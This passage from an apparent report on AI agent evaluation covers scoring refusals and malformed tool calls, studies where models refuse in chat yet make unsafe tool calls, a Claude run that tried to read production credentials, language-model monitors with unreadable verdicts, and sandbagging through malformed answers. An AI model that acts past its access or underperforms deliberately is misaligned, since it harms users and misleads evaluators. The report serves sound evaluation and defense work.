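The refusal in the third row can cause the opposite error. If the scaffold requires every run to end with a `decide_refund` call, a grader may fail the run for invalid output even though the agent decided correctly. Under METR's guidelines, a refusal would count as a spurious failure, because the guidelines are for measuring what a model could do if it cooperated. For a claim about the agent's choices, this refusal is the desired result. An evaluator who uses the same runs for claims about capability and choices has to score refusals differently for each.

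Counting malformed calls as safe makes less capable models look safer. Suppose two agents each receive 100 requests to make an unsafe payment, and each tries to make it in 60 of them. The first agent formats every call correctly, while the second gets the format wrong in half of its calls. A grader that checks only whether payments went through will record unsafe behavior in 60% of the first agent's runs and 30% of the second's. If the developer fixes the second agent's formatting, its recorded rate of unsafe behavior will double even though its choices haven't changed.

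A model that rarely uses tools gains a similar advantage. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models on requests for forbidden actions in regulated fields such as finance and pharmaceuticals. It scored each call when the model attempted it, before any software could block it, so the scores suit a claim about the model's choices. With a neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no forbidden call in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models. But Claude made no tool call in 74% of its runs. Among runs with at least one call, the share without a forbidden call was only 11% to 24% across all six models.

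That second comparison doesn't prove that the models judge equally well. In most of the test's fields, any call to a tool that reads data counted as forbidden, so a run that included a tool call was likely to fail by definition. Not calling a tool may also have been the right response to these requests. To distinguish good judgment from a general reluctance to use tools, an evaluator needs harmless requests that require a tool.

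*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) provides such a comparison for five open-weight models. Command R 7B called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, but all of those calls were unsafe. It also called tools on only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama 3.1 70B. Its low rate of unsafe calls is therefore partly due to how seldom it uses tools.

A report on a model's choices should therefore give the rates of harmful attempts, refusals and undetermined outputs on harmful requests, and the success rate on matched harmless requests. AgentHarm, an earlier benchmark of harmful agent tasks, scores refusals and harmful completion separately, but Cartagena and Teixeira point out that it doesn't report how often both occur in the same run. If an agent refuses in half of its runs and completes the harm in half, those could be separate runs or the same ones.

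### Refusing in text and acting through tools

Several studies in 2026 found that the two kinds of failure often occur together, and that a model's refusal in chat poorly predicts what it will do with tools. Gupta and colleagues gave each model 384 harmful requests, first in chat and then with tools available. They didn't count an empty response or a tool call without text as a refusal. Figures in the table are percentages.

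| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools | Unsafe call on requests refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75.3 | 54.4 | 51.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0 | 28.9 | 22.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 43.5 | 35.4 | 28.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3 | 17.2 | 13.2 |
| Command R 7B | 66.7 | 11.2 | 9.8 |

Qwen and Llama refused about equally often in chat, but Qwen made nearly twice as many unsafe calls. The figures imply that Qwen made an unsafe call on about 52% of the requests it had refused in chat and 62% of those it had not, so a chat refusal was only weak evidence that Qwen would avoid an unsafe call. For Llama, the corresponding rates were about 23% and 48%.

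One of the scoring rules counts an action as unsafe if a required authorization field, such as `approval_ticket`, is missing, so an agent that forgets the field would get the same verdict as one that tries to avoid approval. The rules flagged only 1.4% to 3.4% of runs on harmless requests, so accidental omissions were probably uncommon, but an evaluator should still read the flagged calls.

Offering a model tools seems to change its decision about whether to refuse. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight open-weight models the same harmful requests from AgentHarm under different conditions. Refusal rates were 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points lower when the models were explicitly told to act through a tool than in ordinary chat. The largest drop was for Llama 3.1 8B, from 94.1% to 9.6%. Describing the model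 as an agent in the prompt had little effect on its own, but showing the models the tool schemas lowered refusals by 8.5 to 54.5 points, even when the prompt told them to answer in conversation. A language model judged the chat responses, while a program looked for the relevant tool calls, so some of the difference could come from the scoring.

An agent can also refuse in writing and still attempt the action it refused. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), 33.6% of the harmful calls that open-weight models made came with a genuine written refusal in the same turn. Cartagena and Teixeira found the same behavior in all six models they tested. In the most extreme case, with a prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in text in 266 runs and attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them. Cartagena and Teixeira scored the text of the final message, so in some runs the agent may have made the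 call first and declined afterwards, which wouldn't undo a payment or an export of private records.

Identifying refusals is also an extraction problem. Cartagena and Teixeira used a search pattern to find refusals and compared its results with those of a language-model judge on part of the data. The two agreed 97.1% of the time. In 135 of the 140 disagreements, the pattern missed a refusal that the judge detected.

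To support a claim about an agent's choices, an evaluator should use the tools and prompts of the deployed system. System prompts can greatly affect the results. When Gupta and colleagues added safety reminders, the share of chat refusals followed by unsafe tool calls fell from 25% to 3% for Gemma and from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

### Whether a deployed system is dependable

Both kinds of failure count against dependability because the customer doesn't get the right result in either case, so the strict score is the natural starting point. But a malformed call usually stops with an error that staff can see, while the system carries out a call that is valid but wrong, such as the one that booked the 30-minute meeting for three hours.

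Suppose a shop compares two systems on 1,000 refund requests.

| | System F | System G |
|---|---|---|
| **Malformed calls, passed to staff** | 40 | 5 |
| **Wrong refunds or denials, carried out** | 5 | 20 |
| **Strict score** | 95.5% | 97.5% |

System G has the better strict score, but it makes four times as many wrong decisions that take effect. If staff spend five minutes on each malformed call, System F takes about three more hours of their time but makes 15 fewer wrong decisions that take effect. The shop can decide which system it prefers only if the evaluator reports malformed calls and wrong decisions separately.

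A format failure that stops an action can still cause harm. If an agent's job is to block fraudulent payments, a malformed call to the blocking tool may let a payment through. An error can also do damage after the scaffold has handled it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the researchers worked around a bug by resetting the agent's session and giving it a short summary of the error. With each reset, the agent lost the context it had built up. Evaluators should therefore test what the whole system does after a malformed call, including whether anyone receives an alert.

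Serious wrong decisions may be too rare to appear in a small test. If an evaluator sees no wrong payments in 300 independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% at the 95% confidence level. For a shop with 10,000 requests a year, that would be up to about 100 wrong payments.

A system can also be safer than the model inside it. When Cartagena and Teixeira added software that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from tool results, the share of runs that leaked such data under a neutral prompt fell by 6 to 31 percentage points. They detected no fall in the models' attempts, although their test could have missed one smaller than about 10 points. The blocked calls support a claim that the system is dependable, but they count against a claim that the model makes safe choices.

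The distinction matters if someone later removes the access controls. In one run, Claude recognized that a request was manipulative, reasoned that the tools had their own access controls, and then tried to read four production credentials. The software blocked the attempt, but the same decision would have exposed the credentials in a deployment without such controls.

### What an unreadable verdict should default to

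Many systems use a language model to check an agent's actions before they take effect. Suppose a monitor reads each refund call and writes "allow" or "block" in a JSON field. If the program can't read the verdict, it must either let the call through, which engineers call failing open, or stop it, which they call failing closed.

Here are invented results for 1,000 calls, of which 50 are harmful.

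| Monitor's output | Harmful calls | Harmless calls |
|---|---|---|
| **Block** | 40 | 19 |
| **Allow** | 4 | 903 |
| **Unreadable** | 6 | 28 |

The monitor's apparent performance depends on how the evaluator treats the 34 unreadable verdicts:

| Treatment of unreadable verdicts | Harmful calls stopped | Harmless calls stopped |
|---|---|---|
| **Allow the call** | 80% | 2.0% |
| **Stop the call** | 92% | 4.9% |
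| **Leave it out of the results** | 91% | 2.1% |

Leaving out unreadable verdicts seems to give the best result, but no deployed system can do that, because every call either goes through or doesn't. The evaluator should treat unreadable verdicts the way the deployed system does by default. In this example, they are also four times as common for harmful calls as for other calls (12% against 3%). This could happen if, for example, the monitor refuses in prose to discuss harmful content, in which case an unreadable verdict would itself be a warning sign.

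If a monitor's verdict is unreadable and the action is hard to undo, such as a payment, the system should hold the call and ask for a new verdict. If the new verdict is also unreadable, the system should pass the call to a person, and if nobody is available, the call should stay blocked. If stopping the action could itself cause harm, as with a medical alert, the designers have to compare the harm from wrongly blocking it with the harm from wrongly allowing it, and choose a default before deployment. When a monitor only reviews actions afterwards, the system should list an action with an unreadable verdict as "not reviewed" so that someone looks at it.

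Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) chose a different default in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, which audits whether agents gained scores through unintended shortcuts. A language model acts as the judge, and a program rejects any judgment with missing fields, invalid values or citations of records that don't exist. To confirm a misleading score, the judge must find that a shortcut was available, that the agent used it, and that the grader gave credit for the result. If the evidence is incomplete, the judge records "no" or "partial" and identifies what is missing.

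Defaulting to "no harm found" when evidence is incomplete prevents unfounded accusations in a benchmark, but it would let suspicious calls through in a monitor that controls payments. The "partial" category would still be useful in such a monitor because it keeps uncertain cases visible.

Constrained decoding can prevent unreadable verdicts. As with the refund tool, the schema should include an option such as "unsure", and the designers need a default for that answer too. Evaluators also need to test whether readable verdicts are correct, since the completeness check in *Evaluation Theater* produced clear verdicts but missed all 49 cases of manipulation. An evaluator can test the whole system by planting harmful and harmless calls, and by replacing some verdicts with unreadable text to check that the system applies the intended default.

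### Malformed answers as deliberate underperformance

A model might deliberately perform worse than it can on a test, which researchers call sandbagging, and it could do this by giving malformed answers. An evaluator who claims that a model can't do a task doesn't need to know why its answers are malformed, because counting every malformed answer as a possible success covers deliberate errors too. The motive does matter for a claim about what the model chooses to do, because deliberate errors would mean that the model was misleading its evaluators.

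An evaluator can test whether malformed answers cluster on dangerous items by pairing each dangerous item with a harmless one of similar length and difficulty, and requiring the same format for both. Suppose that in 16 of 100 pairs only the dangerous item gets a malformed answer, and in 3 only the harmless one does. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time.

Such a result shows that something about the dangerous items affects the format, but it doesn't prove that the model failed on purpose. The model may have refused in prose, or a provider's safety filter may have cut off its answer. The dangerous items may also contain unusual symbols or be harder than their partners. The evaluator should set aside refusals and cut-off answers, have people who can't see the answer key look for answers in the remaining responses, and repeat the items in another format. If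 the model then answers the dangerous items correctly, it had the ability all along, whatever caused the errors. If its answers are readable but wrong, it may lack the ability or still be underperforming.

Failing to find a cluster is weaker evidence. A split of 6 to 2 would occur by chance about 29% of the time, so a few deliberate errors would not stand out among 100 pairs. The test also can't detect a model that makes format errors equally often on both kinds of item, or one that gives wrong answers in valid form.

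METR expects success rates to approach 100% on the easiest tasks and to fall as tasks get harder. A model that fails easy tasks may have been poorly elicited, or it may be underperforming deliberately.

METR also suggests testing the evaluation itself with a password-locked model, which developers train to act less capable unless the prompt contains a password. If the evaluation works, the model should get the same score with and without the password. To check how the evaluation handles format failures, the developers could train the model to write malformed answers to dangerous items when the password is missing. METR describes this kind of check as desirable but not a firm requirement. Passing it would show that the evaluator can recover an ability hidden in that way, but a model that underperforms for other reasons might respond differently to the same methods.
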